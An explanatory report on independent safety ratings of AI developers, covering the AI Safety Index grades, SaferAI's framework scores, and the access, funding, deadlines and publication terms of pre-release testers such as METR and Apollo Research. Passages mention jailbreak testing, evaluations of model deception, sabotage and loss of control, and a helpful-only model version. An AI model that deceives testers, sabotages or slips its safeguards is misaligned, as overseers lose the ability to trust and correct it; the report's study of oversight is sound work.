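# Third-party safety ratings of AI developers: who pays for them, how independent they are and how often they are revised

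## What counts as a third-party safety rating, and what makes one independent?

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train general-purpose AI models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, and publish their own accounts of how safe those models are. A third-party safety rating is a judgment of the models' safety by an outside body, called a third-party assessor. The assessor may be a nonprofit, a university, a commercial testing firm or a government institute, and the rating may be a letter grade, a ranking, a test report or a written review.

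Third-party ratings draw much of their raw material from three kinds of document that developers write. A system card accompanies a new model and describes the developer's tests and the safeguards it added. A safety framework is a standing policy that sets out which risks the developer tests for, such as help with biological weapons, and what it will do when a model reaches a given threshold. A risk report is the developer's assessment of the dangers its models pose, and the developer may ask outsiders to review it.

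Readers of these documents can check very little of what is in them. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades nine developers in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), acknowledges that it cannot verify individual company claims and must assume that official reports are truthful. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues explain in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that public documents rarely give the exact conditions of a test, or show whether its result carries over to other settings or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. Publishing more would only partly help, because developers have good reasons to keep some details secret, such as the scenarios they use to test for chemical and biological weapons, and most readers could not interpret much of the rest. Someone with the right expertise has to review the confidential material and tell the public what it shows.

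A developer also has reasons to rate itself leniently. It gains from an early release, and Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their tests or to sign off before they are ready. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, complained in a keynote that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*. Another reason for outside evaluation is that outsiders notice things insiders miss. The UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have found safety problems before release that the developers then fixed.

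Some of the people arguing for auditing work for organizations that would do it. *Frontier AI Auditing* has co-authors from METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, all of which do testing or certification. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, makes a more modest case. It holds that outside assessment can complement internal work but cannot replace it, since internal teams know their own systems best and few outside organizations can yet do the job rigorously. By the Forum's account, developers bring assessors in at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results. Both sides see value in outside checks but differ over who should decide when a check happens and how far it goes.

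### Five kinds of assessment

A company rating is a grade or score for a developer's safety practices as a whole. Reviewers for the AI Safety Index work from public documents and a voluntary survey, which four of the nine developers did not answer in 2026.

A model leaderboard ranks individual models by their results on safety tests. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced one in December 2026, built from four public tests and one that the firm designed to check whether a model still refuses harmful requests when users try common tricks. The score rewards a model for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, since a model that refused everything would otherwise rank first. The leaderboard is meant to help customers choose a model. It doesn't cover how well the developer guards its systems against theft or who in the company can stop a release, so a careless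 company's model could in principle rank high.

Pre-release testing gives outsiders access to a model before the public can use it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol this way. OpenAI supplied the final model, a version that METR calls "railfree", the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers) and replies to a questionnaire. The developer is the first to use the results and can still change the model or hold it back. Other people often learn of the test from the system card, where developers sometimes don't name the testers.

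The Frontier Model Forum separates three purposes that outside testers can serve. They may confirm the developer's own tests, for example by running them again. They may apply different methods of their own. Or they may provide expertise and staff that the developer lacks. In that third case, they are designing tests for the developer more than judging its claims, so the result would be hard to call a rating.

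Reviewers of a risk report mainly check its argument, looking for weak links between the test results and the conclusion that the risk is acceptable. For instance, the developer may have treated a failure to find a danger as proof that there is none. The Forum acknowledges that this kind of review is limited because the documents describe how safeguards should work, which may differ from how they work under stress. An early example is METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models.

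An audit checks a developer's claims and practices against a stated standard, using non-public information. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its security, how it makes decisions and the models that only its own staff use, so that investors, insurers and regulators can rely on the findings. They say no audit of that kind existed as of December 2025, but they count METR's review of the sabotage report among the first audits at the lowest of the four levels of assurance they propose. At that level the auditor still takes the company's statements largely on trust, so the difference between a review and an audit is one of degree.

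| Kind | Subject | Evidence | Main users | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company rating | The developer as a whole | Public and volunteered | General public, policymakers | AI Safety Index (Future of Life Institute) |
| Model leaderboard | Individual models | Tests on models open to the public | Customers choosing a model | Safety Index (Artificial Analysis) |
| Pre-release testing | One model | Confidential access on terms agreed with the developer | The developer, then readers of the system card | GPT-5.6 Sol (METR) |
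| Review of a risk report | The developer's argument about its models | The report, sometimes with confidential material behind it | The developer, policymakers, researchers | METR on Anthropic's sabotage risk report |
| Audit | The developer and its models | Confidential, held against a stated standard | Investors, insurers, regulators, customers | None in the full sense by December 2025, according to Brundage and colleagues |

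Embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's, could do any of the last three jobs.

### Five parts of independence

In ordinary use, "independent" may mean only that the assessor and the developer are separate organizations. *Frontier AI Auditing* requires at least that much, which excludes a company's internal audit department even if it is separate from the product teams. But separate organizations can still have ties to each other. In its 2026 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked developers about any financial ties, governance ties or material commercial dependency between them and each outside evaluator. Independence also depends on who controls access and publication, and an assessor may be independent in some of these respects but not others.

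Money is the most familiar of the five. The simplest safeguard is to bar fees that depend on the verdict, but an assessor who wants to be hired again may still want to please the client. Other professions therefore monitor the share of a firm's annual fees that comes from any single client, typically against a benchmark of 10% or 15%. Brundage and colleagues suspect that AI auditors would find it hard to stay below such a benchmark because there are so few leading developers to work for.

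Ownership and governance cover shares, board seats and people who move between developers and auditors. The same authors would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in a company they audit, and would require a waiting period for anyone who moves between developer and auditor. Both rules are currently awkward to apply because many qualified people own stock in a developer, and former employees of a private company cannot easily sell it.

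Other business with the developer includes consulting, data sales and joint projects. Artificial Analysis launched its leaderboard alongside a catalog of risks that it developed in partnership with NVIDIA and Microsoft. Another 24 organizations supported the work, including some that train models, such as AI21 and NAVER. Industry partners also identified the harms that the leaderboard covers first. Companies with an interest in the ranking therefore helped choose what it measures, which affects the results, though none of this is evidence that anyone influenced a score.

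Control over access means the power to decide who sees what, and when. Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators get no more access than an ordinary user. Developers decide whether to grant more under a private contract, and what they grant is sometimes generous. In a survey response published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said the access it gave outside testers included a version with the safety filters switched off and another without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

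A developer loses much of this control once it releases the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone can then run the model without permission. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluations that fit this pattern. METR carried out 12 of them in partnership with developers, and the other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which publish the weights of most of their models.

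Control over publication is the power to edit, delay or stop a report. The terms here also vary with the kind of test. OpenAI said in the same survey response that evaluators may publish without its approval after release if they independently tested the version the public uses.

METR is more independent in its funding than in what it can publish. It accepts no compensation for its evaluations, though OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it free access and tokens (units of model use that it would otherwise have to buy). For its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the text. OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information.

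According to METR, both sides understood the review to be about confidentiality, and it didn't change the report's conclusions or tone. METR still warns readers against treating the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". The weakness is that OpenAI held rights it could have used to alter a finding, though there is no sign that it did. But readers have only METR's word that it didn't, and the public might never hear about a report that a developer blocked.

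Assessors with more access to a developer's confidential information tend to have less freedom to publish. A developer that shares secrets wants a say over what appears in print, and METR considers that reasonable for technical details. The Future of Life Institute instead works mostly from public material, so it has to take the developers at their word. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators maximize transparency by default, so that others can judge the quality and limits of a test and, where feasible, repeat it. An assessor under a contract like METR's cannot follow that advice without the developer's approval.

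### Cut-off, lag and interval

A rating can be independent in all five respects and still be out of date. The evidence cut-off is the date after which the assessor considers no new evidence. The publication lag is the time from the cut-off to publication, and the revision interval is the time from one edition to the next. Just before a new edition appears, the time since the old edition's cut-off is the publication lag plus the revision interval.

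The 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index, for example, had a cut-off of June 3 and came out in July, four to eight weeks later. The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), came out about seven months earlier, in December 2025. If the next edition takes as long, readers will be relying on evidence that is eight or nine months old by then. METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26, too late for the 2026 cut-off but before the grades appeared.

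An assessor can revise a rating on a schedule or in response to an event, such as a model release or a serious incident. Brundage and colleagues recommend both, depending on how fast the subject of the assessment changes. Governance and safety culture change slowly, so a deep review once or twice a year may be enough. Releases, training runs and incidents should each trigger their own review. For behavior that can change from one day to the next, they propose automated monitoring, because a sound conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. Deciding which events should trigger a review is difficult. Developers update their models often, sometimes in small steps, and nobody has yet settled how large a change must be before an earlier rating no longer applies.

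Company ratings mostly come out on a schedule, while pre-release tests take place when a model is about to be released. Leaderboards can fall in between. Artificial Analysis keeps live results on one page but does not update its launch article, so anyone who quotes the article is quoting scores from December 2026, even if they have since changed.

Independence also depends on what triggers an assessment. An assessor that follows a regular schedule can set the date itself, but if a release triggers the assessment, the developer sets the date. In a confidential test, the developer can also influence how many days or weeks the testers have before the release.

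## How independent are the company ratings that developers do not pay for?

Developers do not pay to appear in the AI Safety Index and cannot opt out of it, so its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, does not risk losing a client when it gives a bad grade. However, the institute relies on what developers choose to publish, and it campaigns on the same issues that it grades.

### How the AI Safety Index produces a grade

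For the 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute chose nine companies, mainly by their rank on Arena, a public leaderboard of model capability. It also wanted at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten, but the institute kept it for one more edition because the company was still investing heavily in advanced research.

The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators, such as whether outsiders tested a model before release and whether employees can report safety concerns without retaliation. They sorted this evidence into six domains and passed it to seven reviewers whom the institute had selected. The reviewers gave each company a letter grade only in the domains that matched their expertise. A short scale defined the grades in each domain. For current harms, a B means rare, moderate failures and an F means widespread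 failures with minimal safeguards. Within a domain, reviewers could weigh the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get the company's overall score.

The scores use the US grade point scale, on which an A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0 and an F 0, with steps of 0.3 or 0.4 for a plus or minus. "Existential safety" in the table means preparation for extreme risks from future systems that could match or exceed human abilities.

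| Company | Overall | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Answered survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | Yes |
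| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- | No |

Anthropic's six letter grades convert to 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3, which average 2.55, but its published score is 2.66. The institute probably averaged the exact domain scores and rounded them down only when displaying them as letters. A domain score of 2.5, for instance, would appear as a C+, which converts back to 2.3. Averaging the converted letters gives a result below the published score for all nine companies, as expected if the letters are rounded down. Anthropic's overall grade also suggests rounding down, since ordinary rounding would have turned its 2.66 into a B-, which is worth 2.7.

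Rounding matters most for companies close to a boundary. xAI failed with 0.65, when 0.7 would have been a D-. OpenAI dropped to a C from a C+ in the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 edition, where it had scored only 2.31. (The text of the 2026 edition still gives OpenAI a C+, which contradicts the table of results.) OpenAI's small drop means very little, because if one reviewer had graded it a full letter higher in one domain, its overall score would have risen by at least 0.024 (one point divided by seven reviewers and six domains), about enough to restore the C+.

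The institute keeps individual grades confidential, which may make it easier for reviewers to be frank but prevents readers from seeing how far they agreed or how they weighed the evidence. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic had undermined safety frameworks across the industry when it weakened its promise to pause development. Yet Anthropic's average grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B- between the two editions. Perhaps the other reviewers thought that a more detailed framework made up for the weaker promise, but readers cannot tell from the averages alone.

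### Where the money comes from

The Future of Life Institute says in *Finances* that it accepts no donations from big technology companies, companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, or governments. Its funding comes mostly from cryptocurrency that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, donated in 2021. According to the institute's *Frequently asked questions*, the gift created an endowment that supplies the operating budget.

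InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute*, a profile on a website about the funding of advocacy groups, puts the gift at $665.8 million. The institute probably received less in cash, since other reports put the proceeds at around $500 million. Either sum would let it operate for years without having to please new donors. In 2023 it took in only about $625,000, nearly all of it from one person. In 2025 it spent $46.2 million and did little fundraising.

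Buterin, the institute's largest donor, has no role in its decisions and appears to disagree with some of them. *Vitalik Buterin clarifies split with Future of Life Institute*, a short news item from the cryptocurrency exchange BingX, reports that he no longer considers himself closely aligned with the institute and objected to its move from a broad agenda on existential risk to cultural and political advocacy around AI. If the report is right, he does not control how the institute uses his money.

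The Future of Life Institute still has some older ties to the industry. Elon Musk, whose company xAI is among the nine rated companies, paid for the institute's first grant program soon after its founding in 2014. There is no sign that this made the rating more lenient, since xAI received an F. Jaan Tallinn, another past donor, has been on the board since the beginning and votes as one of five directors. The institute says all directors follow the same conflict-of-interest policy.

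A ban on donations does not cover investments, however. A director or reviewer with shares in a developer would have a stake in its grade even if the developer had never given the Future of Life Institute anything. The institute also gave $26.7 million in grants to charities in 2025, so a reviewer's organization could depend on it for money. The institute says it chose reviewers who had no conflicts of interest, but readers cannot confirm this from its reviewer profiles, which list posts and achievements but not shareholdings or grants from the institute.

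### The institute's own agenda

The Future of Life Institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risks (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). When the 2026 grades came out, its chair, Max Tegmark, accused AI companies of "sprinting toward a cliff". He had blamed the previous round's poor grades on a lack of regulation (Fortune, 2025). The institute openly wants the index to put reputational pressure on companies, which low grades do better than high ones.

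Several reviewers share the institute's concerns. Axios names the professors Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj, and reports that Russell gave dire warnings about AI at a United Nations conference. A fourth reviewer, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. The reviewers are volunteers, and none of their listed posts is at a developer. Experts on severe AI risks who have no opinion about them would be hard to find, but the institute could have included someone who thinks the risks are exaggerated, and that reviewer might well have graded more generously.

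The choice of indicators raises a similar concern. The Future of Life Institute's ten indicators for information sharing include one for answering its own survey and one for endorsing the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025. This open letter calls for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development can be safe and controllable. Answering the survey is at least a form of openness, but a company could be careful about safety and still reject the ban, which is a political position.

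These two indicators probably made little difference. If reviewers weighted all ten indicators equally, these two would make up one thirtieth of the overall score, or at most 0.14 points. Z.ai answered the survey and is the only one of the nine companies whose chief executive signed the statement. It still got a D for information sharing, the same as Alibaba Cloud and xAI, which did neither. Anthropic got the highest grade in that domain although none of its leaders had signed.

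Two other indicators in that domain may matter more. They cover whether a company's leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks and what position the company takes on safety legislation. Under the grading scale, a company must advocate for stronger standards to earn an A and can get an F for working against regulation. A chief executive who sincerely believes that the risks are overblown will therefore lower the company's score by saying so.

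The institute also devotes one domain to existential safety, and it acknowledges that leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address this subject. No company got more than a D+ in that domain.

One way to test the influence of these choices is to leave out a domain and average the remaining letter grades. Without existential safety, Anthropic rises from 2.55 to 2.80, OpenAI from 2.10 to 2.26 and Google DeepMind from 1.95 to 2.14. Without information sharing, all nine companies do worse, because each scored above its own average there. Neither change alters the order of the companies. The emphasis on existential risk lowers the grades, but it does not explain why Anthropic comes first and Mistral last. The test cannot show how a different panel would have graded the same evidence.

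The Future of Life Institute has some safeguards against bias. Its staff followed the same search procedures for every company, and reviewers graded against fixed standards instead of ranking companies against each other. The institute publishes the evidence and the survey answers, so a company can point to a specific mistake. It also gave reviewers background on Chinese regulation. Chinese developers often follow government standards and draft rules where American ones would publish a voluntary policy, so a reviewer who looked only for voluntary policies could underrate them. These measures mostly reduce bias in the evidence, but the institute still chooses the questions and the reviewers.

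Mistral told Axios that the approach penalizes open models such as its own. Because Mistral publishes its models' weights, businesses can train the models further and build in the safety controls they need. Mistral added that open models are a check on a handful of companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone else.

The complaint is fair for some indicators. For example, reviewers credit companies that stop customers from removing safeguards through further training, which is hard to do once anyone can download the model. But most of Mistral's low grades have other causes. Mistral could publish a safety framework and still release its weights, but it has not published one, even though it signed the 2024 AI Seoul Summit commitments, which require it. Alibaba Cloud also publishes the weights of most of its Qwen models, and it got a C- for current harms, while Mistral got an F. Mistral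 also did not answer the survey, where it could have explained how its safety practices differ.

### What developers still control

The Future of Life Institute can grade a company without its consent but cannot make it disclose anything. The institute acknowledges that it is often hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. A careful but secretive company may get the same grade as a careless one. In some areas there is too little information to grade at all. For example, companies rarely reveal how much they invest in protecting their model weights from theft, so the institute looks at how they assess the cybersecurity risks of their models, which does not measure that investment.

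The survey is supposed to fill such gaps, but companies may skip any of its roughly 35 questions. Google DeepMind and Z.ai skipped all 16 questions on whistleblowing by replying that nothing had changed since the year before. Even so, Tegmark told Axios that participation shows companies care about the results, since hardly any were interested at first.

The five companies that answered also took the top five places. This does not prove that answering improves a grade, since companies that are generally open are more likely to reply. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the first edition for which it sent no answers, but in that edition reviewers also criticized it over reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to create sexual images of minors. Not replying may have hurt xAI's grade, but it cannot have been the only reason for the fall.

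If a company declines to answer, the institute has less information but can still publish. METR did not have that freedom with its report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Some of the evidence comes from sources that developers do not control. The Future of Life Institute uses safety tests by Stanford University and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, as well as court cases and investigative journalism. These sources can show a gap between a company's policy and its conduct. For example, Meta's whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well, but reviewers lowered the grade because Meta had enforced an agreement that barred a person from criticizing the company.

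Journalists and courts can only help where something has come to light. Reviewers found little information on whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral and disagreed about how to treat this. Some said there was not much to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation. At a company that discloses little, a lack of reported incidents is weak evidence of good conduct.

### Other ratings and the evidence they share

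SaferAI, a French nonprofit, published its first ratings of AI companies in October 2024, as Chow (2024) reported in *Time*. It now rates the safety frameworks that developers publish, a narrower subject than that of the AI Safety Index. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of these frameworks for SaferAI against 65 weighted criteria. Scores on each criterion range from 0% if the framework does not mention it to 100% for exemplary treatment, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025).

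Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would still score only 51%. Scores are this low partly because SaferAI holds AI developers to the standards it would expect of aviation or nuclear power, industries that have had decades to develop their methods. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural for such a young field. SaferAI also set the standard itself, and *Towards quantitative AI risk management* describes how the group wrote a framework for managing AI risks and then turned it into a rating system.

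SaferAI is more open about its scoring than the Future of Life Institute. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, Stelling and colleagues publish a score, the relevant quotations, their reasoning and a suggestion for improvement. Anyone who disagrees with a score can find the passage it is based on. However, they rate written commitments, which may differ from what a company does. They also check whether a commitment is present more than how good it is, so a company could raise its score by rewriting its commitments without changing its practices.

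SaferAI's funding is harder to assess. On Manifund, a charitable funding platform, one grantmaker was willing in principle to cover at least the next $300,000 of the group's funding gap. SaferAI evidently seeks charitable grants, but this does not show whether it also takes money from developers. According to the grantmaker, SaferAI also advises policymakers and works on technical standards, so it too has an interest in the policies that its ratings might support.

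AI Lab Watch is the project of one person, Zach Stein-Perlman, who evaluated what leading companies were doing to avert catastrophic risks. The Foundation Model Transparency Index comes from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models and measures how much developers disclose. A company can be open about poor practices, so a high score doesn't mean that it is safe. The Future of Life Institute describes both projects as related work but doesn't cover their funding, so its description doesn't establish whether either is financially independent.

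| Rating | Who assigns the scores | Subject | Main evidence | Money from developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Seven volunteers chosen by the Future of Life Institute | Company as a whole | Public documents, a survey, outside safety tests and news reports | None, according to the institute |
| SaferAI's ratings | SaferAI's staff | Published safety frameworks | The frameworks | Not established |
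| AI Lab Watch | Zach Stein-Perlman | Work to avert catastrophic risks | Includes published safety research | Not established |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Stanford researchers | Openness | Developers' disclosures | Not established |

These ratings overlap. The Future of Life Institute adopted SaferAI's indicators for grading safety frameworks and drew on evidence that SaferAI had collected. The institute's section on existential safety includes AI Lab Watch's record of published safety research, expanded with newer work and more companies. Two of the institute's tests for current harms come from the same Stanford center as the transparency index.

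The overlap makes agreement between the ratings less informative. Both SaferAI and the institute's reviewers put Anthropic's safety framework first. If SaferAI had overlooked or misread a passage, the reviewers could easily have repeated the mistake. The Future of Life Institute (2025) presented SaferAI's ratings alongside its own in a newsletter, where readers could mistake them for independent confirmation of the same result.

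The scoring was separate, because SaferAI supplied evidence and left the grades to the reviewers. The two groups also differ in how strict they are. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic's framework a C+, and Stelling and colleagues gave it 34%. A C+ would normally be read as a mediocre framework, and 34% as one missing most of what it should contain. The difference is evidence that a grade depends heavily on the standard used.

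Even raters with nothing else in common would mostly be reading the same company documents. Their agreement could confirm that they had understood a company's promises, but not that the company keeps them.

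## On what terms do developers hire outside testers before a release?

Company ratings are based mainly on what developers write about themselves. Outside testers can examine a model directly before release, but the developer chooses the testers, sets their deadline and often pays them. For its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute asked companies six questions about these arrangements. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta said they had commissioned outside tests of their most capable public model, while Z.ai said it had not.

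### The testers

The developers named two government bodies as testers, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The other testers are nonprofits and commercial firms. Some of them look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards.

| Developer | Testers named | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | CAISI, UK AISI, Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio, Gray Swan, FAR.AI | Hacking, biological and chemical risks, deception, jailbreaks |
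| Anthropic | UK AISI | Hacking |
| Google DeepMind | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Hacking, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, manipulation, loss of control |
| Meta | Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio, Scale AI, Handshake AI, Deloitte, Faculty AI, Frontier Design | Hacking, biosecurity, deception, loss of control, harmful requests, jailbreaks |
| Z.ai | None | None |

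OpenAI also named METR, which had early access to GPT-5.5 but chose not to test it directly.

A few organizations do much of this work. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive people, worked for three of the four developers. Irregular, which tests hacking skills, and SecureBio, which tests what models can do in biology, each worked for two. A flaw in one tester's method could therefore mislead the public about several companies' models.

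The lists are not equally complete. Anthropic referred readers to its system cards, so it may have used more than the one tester it listed. Google DeepMind gave its three names as examples from a larger group. All four developers named at least one tester, whereas one company in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) confirmed that it used outside organizations but declined to identify them.

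Meta engaged Deloitte, Faculty AI, SecureBio and Frontier Design for biosecurity work that included modeling threats, designing experiments and interpreting the results. Their involvement may well have improved Meta's assessment, but a firm that helped design an experiment is badly placed to judge whether it was the right one to run.

### How much access they get

The survey listed five levels of access, from the ordinary service with its filters in place up to the model's weights and internal calculations. OpenAI and Meta reported giving testers the middle level, a "helpful-only" model that answers any request, even a harmful one. Testers need this version because a refusal can hide what a model can do. Google DeepMind reported giving the level below. It switched off the filters relevant to each tester's subject, but the model could presumably still refuse requests.

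No developer reported letting testers train the model further or inspect its weights. Without such access, testers cannot carry out the important test of whether someone who stole the model could bring out dangerous abilities by training it further. OpenAI ran this kind of test itself on gpt-oss, whose weights it released, and asked outsiders to review its methods and results. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), few organizations outside the major developers have the infrastructure and expertise for such experiments. OpenAI changed the experiment in response to the reviewers' comments and published its reasons where it rejected their advice. Outside review can evidently improve such a test, but the reviewers still rely on the developer to run it properly.

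The survey answers give only the highest level of access that any tester received. By default, OpenAI gives testers the versions meant for the public, and it grants more access when a test requires it. UK AISI got unusually detailed information about GPT-5.5 as part of a longer collaboration. OpenAI showed UK AISI prototype safeguards, the design of the monitoring system, its policy on biological content and the reasoning of the monitoring models. UK AISI could therefore look for weak points without first guessing how the safeguards worked.

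OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all let testers send more requests than ordinary customers could, but still capped the number. OpenAI and Google DeepMind said the limit can depend on what is technically feasible. A cap matters most for rare behavior. If a model does something dangerous once in a thousand attempts, a tester limited to a few hundred will probably miss it.

Testers also have to protect their questions. A developer that keeps a copy could train later models on them, deliberately or by accident, and the test would then measure memory rather than ability. Google DeepMind says it does not log outside testers' prompts or the model's answers, though testers share them when both sides agree. OpenAI offers to retain nothing if a tester asks, but for some new models this is not technically possible before release.

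Developers have security reasons to limit outside testers' access. OpenAI disclosed that a configuration error had let models reach the internet during hacking tests that Irregular had set up and meant to keep offline. Such a mistake can do more damage when the model is more capable and has fewer safeguards. A small nonprofit may struggle to meet the security requirements that a developer can reasonably impose.

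Informal contact with a developer's staff can matter as much as the formal terms, because employees know which results surprised them and which tests they skipped. CNBC (2026) reported in early October that OpenAI had fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed OpenAI had fired them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak to third parties, and testers would learn less if that fear spread.

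### How long they have

OpenAI reported that its longest period of continuous access was between two and three weeks on the survey's scale. One other developer gave the same answer, and none reported a longer period.

Other testers may have had much less time, since the institute asked only about the longest period. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test Astra, a later model. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and ended up with four. Several testing organizations have voluntarily adopted AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for their work. According to AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days, five times what SecureBio got.

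SecureBio's experience seems to be common. Dave Kasten, head of policy at Palisade Research, a group that studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the developers' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, states that reviews of a developer's safety argument work best when reviewers have enough time for a thorough analysis and can discuss problems with the developer as they go.

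Short deadlines weaken reassuring results much more than alarming ones. If SecureBio's staff get dangerous help from a model within four days, the finding is valid despite the short test, but if they find nothing, they may just have run out of time. Developers have more use for reassuring results when they announce a model.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that testing is rushed because companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. A tester can refuse a bad offer, but the developer may then release the model without that test.

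OpenAI said that outside testers finished testing only after many teams within the company already had the model for normal use, so their results could influence the public release but not the decision to give those teams access. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave testers early versions as well as the final release candidates. Early versions allow more time for testing, but the developer may still change the model afterwards, and testers then have to check which of their results still hold.

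### Who approves what the public reads

Testers who work with OpenAI before a release sign nondisclosure agreements, and OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts. One contract requires a tester to get written approval before publishing or disclosing its work. Its definition of confidential information includes the output of unreleased models, the tester's own work and the terms of the contract itself. The wording also allows OpenAI to own the tester's work and license it back to the tester for research and publication.

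Testers may publish results from the public version of a model, but this freedom does not extend to early versions or to a helpful-only model that OpenAI keeps private. OpenAI therefore has the most control over results that the public could not get any other way. Under another excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, but the developer will probably have replaced the model by then.

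OpenAI says that it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Reviewing for accuracy gives it more room to object, because it may dispute the tester's interpretation of the facts as well as correct real mistakes. For example, the tester might see a behavior as deception while OpenAI sees it as a harmless error. OpenAI would then have the right to withhold approval, and the tester's only leverage would be its reputation.

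OpenAI also has the final say over what a system card contains. It may publish excerpts agreed with the tester or write its own summary, which the tester checks for factual errors. Google DeepMind also keeps the final say and publishes only high-level summaries of the results. None of the developers in the survey chose the answer that they had promised in advance to reprint an independent report without redactions.

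In its survey answer, OpenAI cited METR as evidence that its redactions do no harm. After one such review, METR wrote, "We did not make changes to conclusions, takeaways or tone", and it gave a similar assurance about its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. But METR takes no fees and would have little to lose by refusing a bad edit. A tester that earned much of its income from OpenAI might accept changes that METR would reject, so METR's experience is only weak evidence about other testers.

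Terms have improved since METR's first tests. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, a statement from that period, describes METR's work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots and says METR had no right to disclose its findings to anyone outside the companies. METR, Apollo Research and Irregular have all since published reports, which OpenAI reviewed before publication, on OpenAI's models.

OpenAI said that some testers also prefer to keep their full findings private, citing certain government tests by CAISI and UK AISI. A government may have good reason not to publish a detailed account of how a model could help an attacker. As a result, two of the testers with the fewest financial ties to OpenAI do not always tell the public what they found.

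A tester's relationship with a developer may itself be confidential. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of information, from public to highly restricted. The policy covers METR's relationships with developers and its funding, as well as access to unreleased models. METR discloses more about its ties than most testers do, but readers still may not know everything about them.

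### What the developers say about money

The Future of Life Institute asked each developer how independent its testers were. OpenAI listed only CAISI, UK AISI and METR as having no financial ties to it, and the same three as having no material commercial dependency. Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio appear only on its list of testers without governance ties, such as a shared board member. Gray Swan and FAR.AI, which looked for jailbreaks in GPT-5.5, are on none of the three lists.

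The omission probably means that OpenAI has financial ties to Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio, most likely because it pays them for testing. Payment would fit Apollo Research's policy of asking for market-rate fees. The omission does not show how much OpenAI pays, what share of a tester's income comes from it, or whether money affected a result. It also does not prove that any of the three depends on OpenAI, because OpenAI may have been unable to rule out dependence without seeing their accounts.

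Even less can be concluded about Gray Swan and FAR.AI. OpenAI may have left them out because it considered searching for jailbreaks a separate kind of work, but if they had no ties at all, OpenAI could easily have said so.

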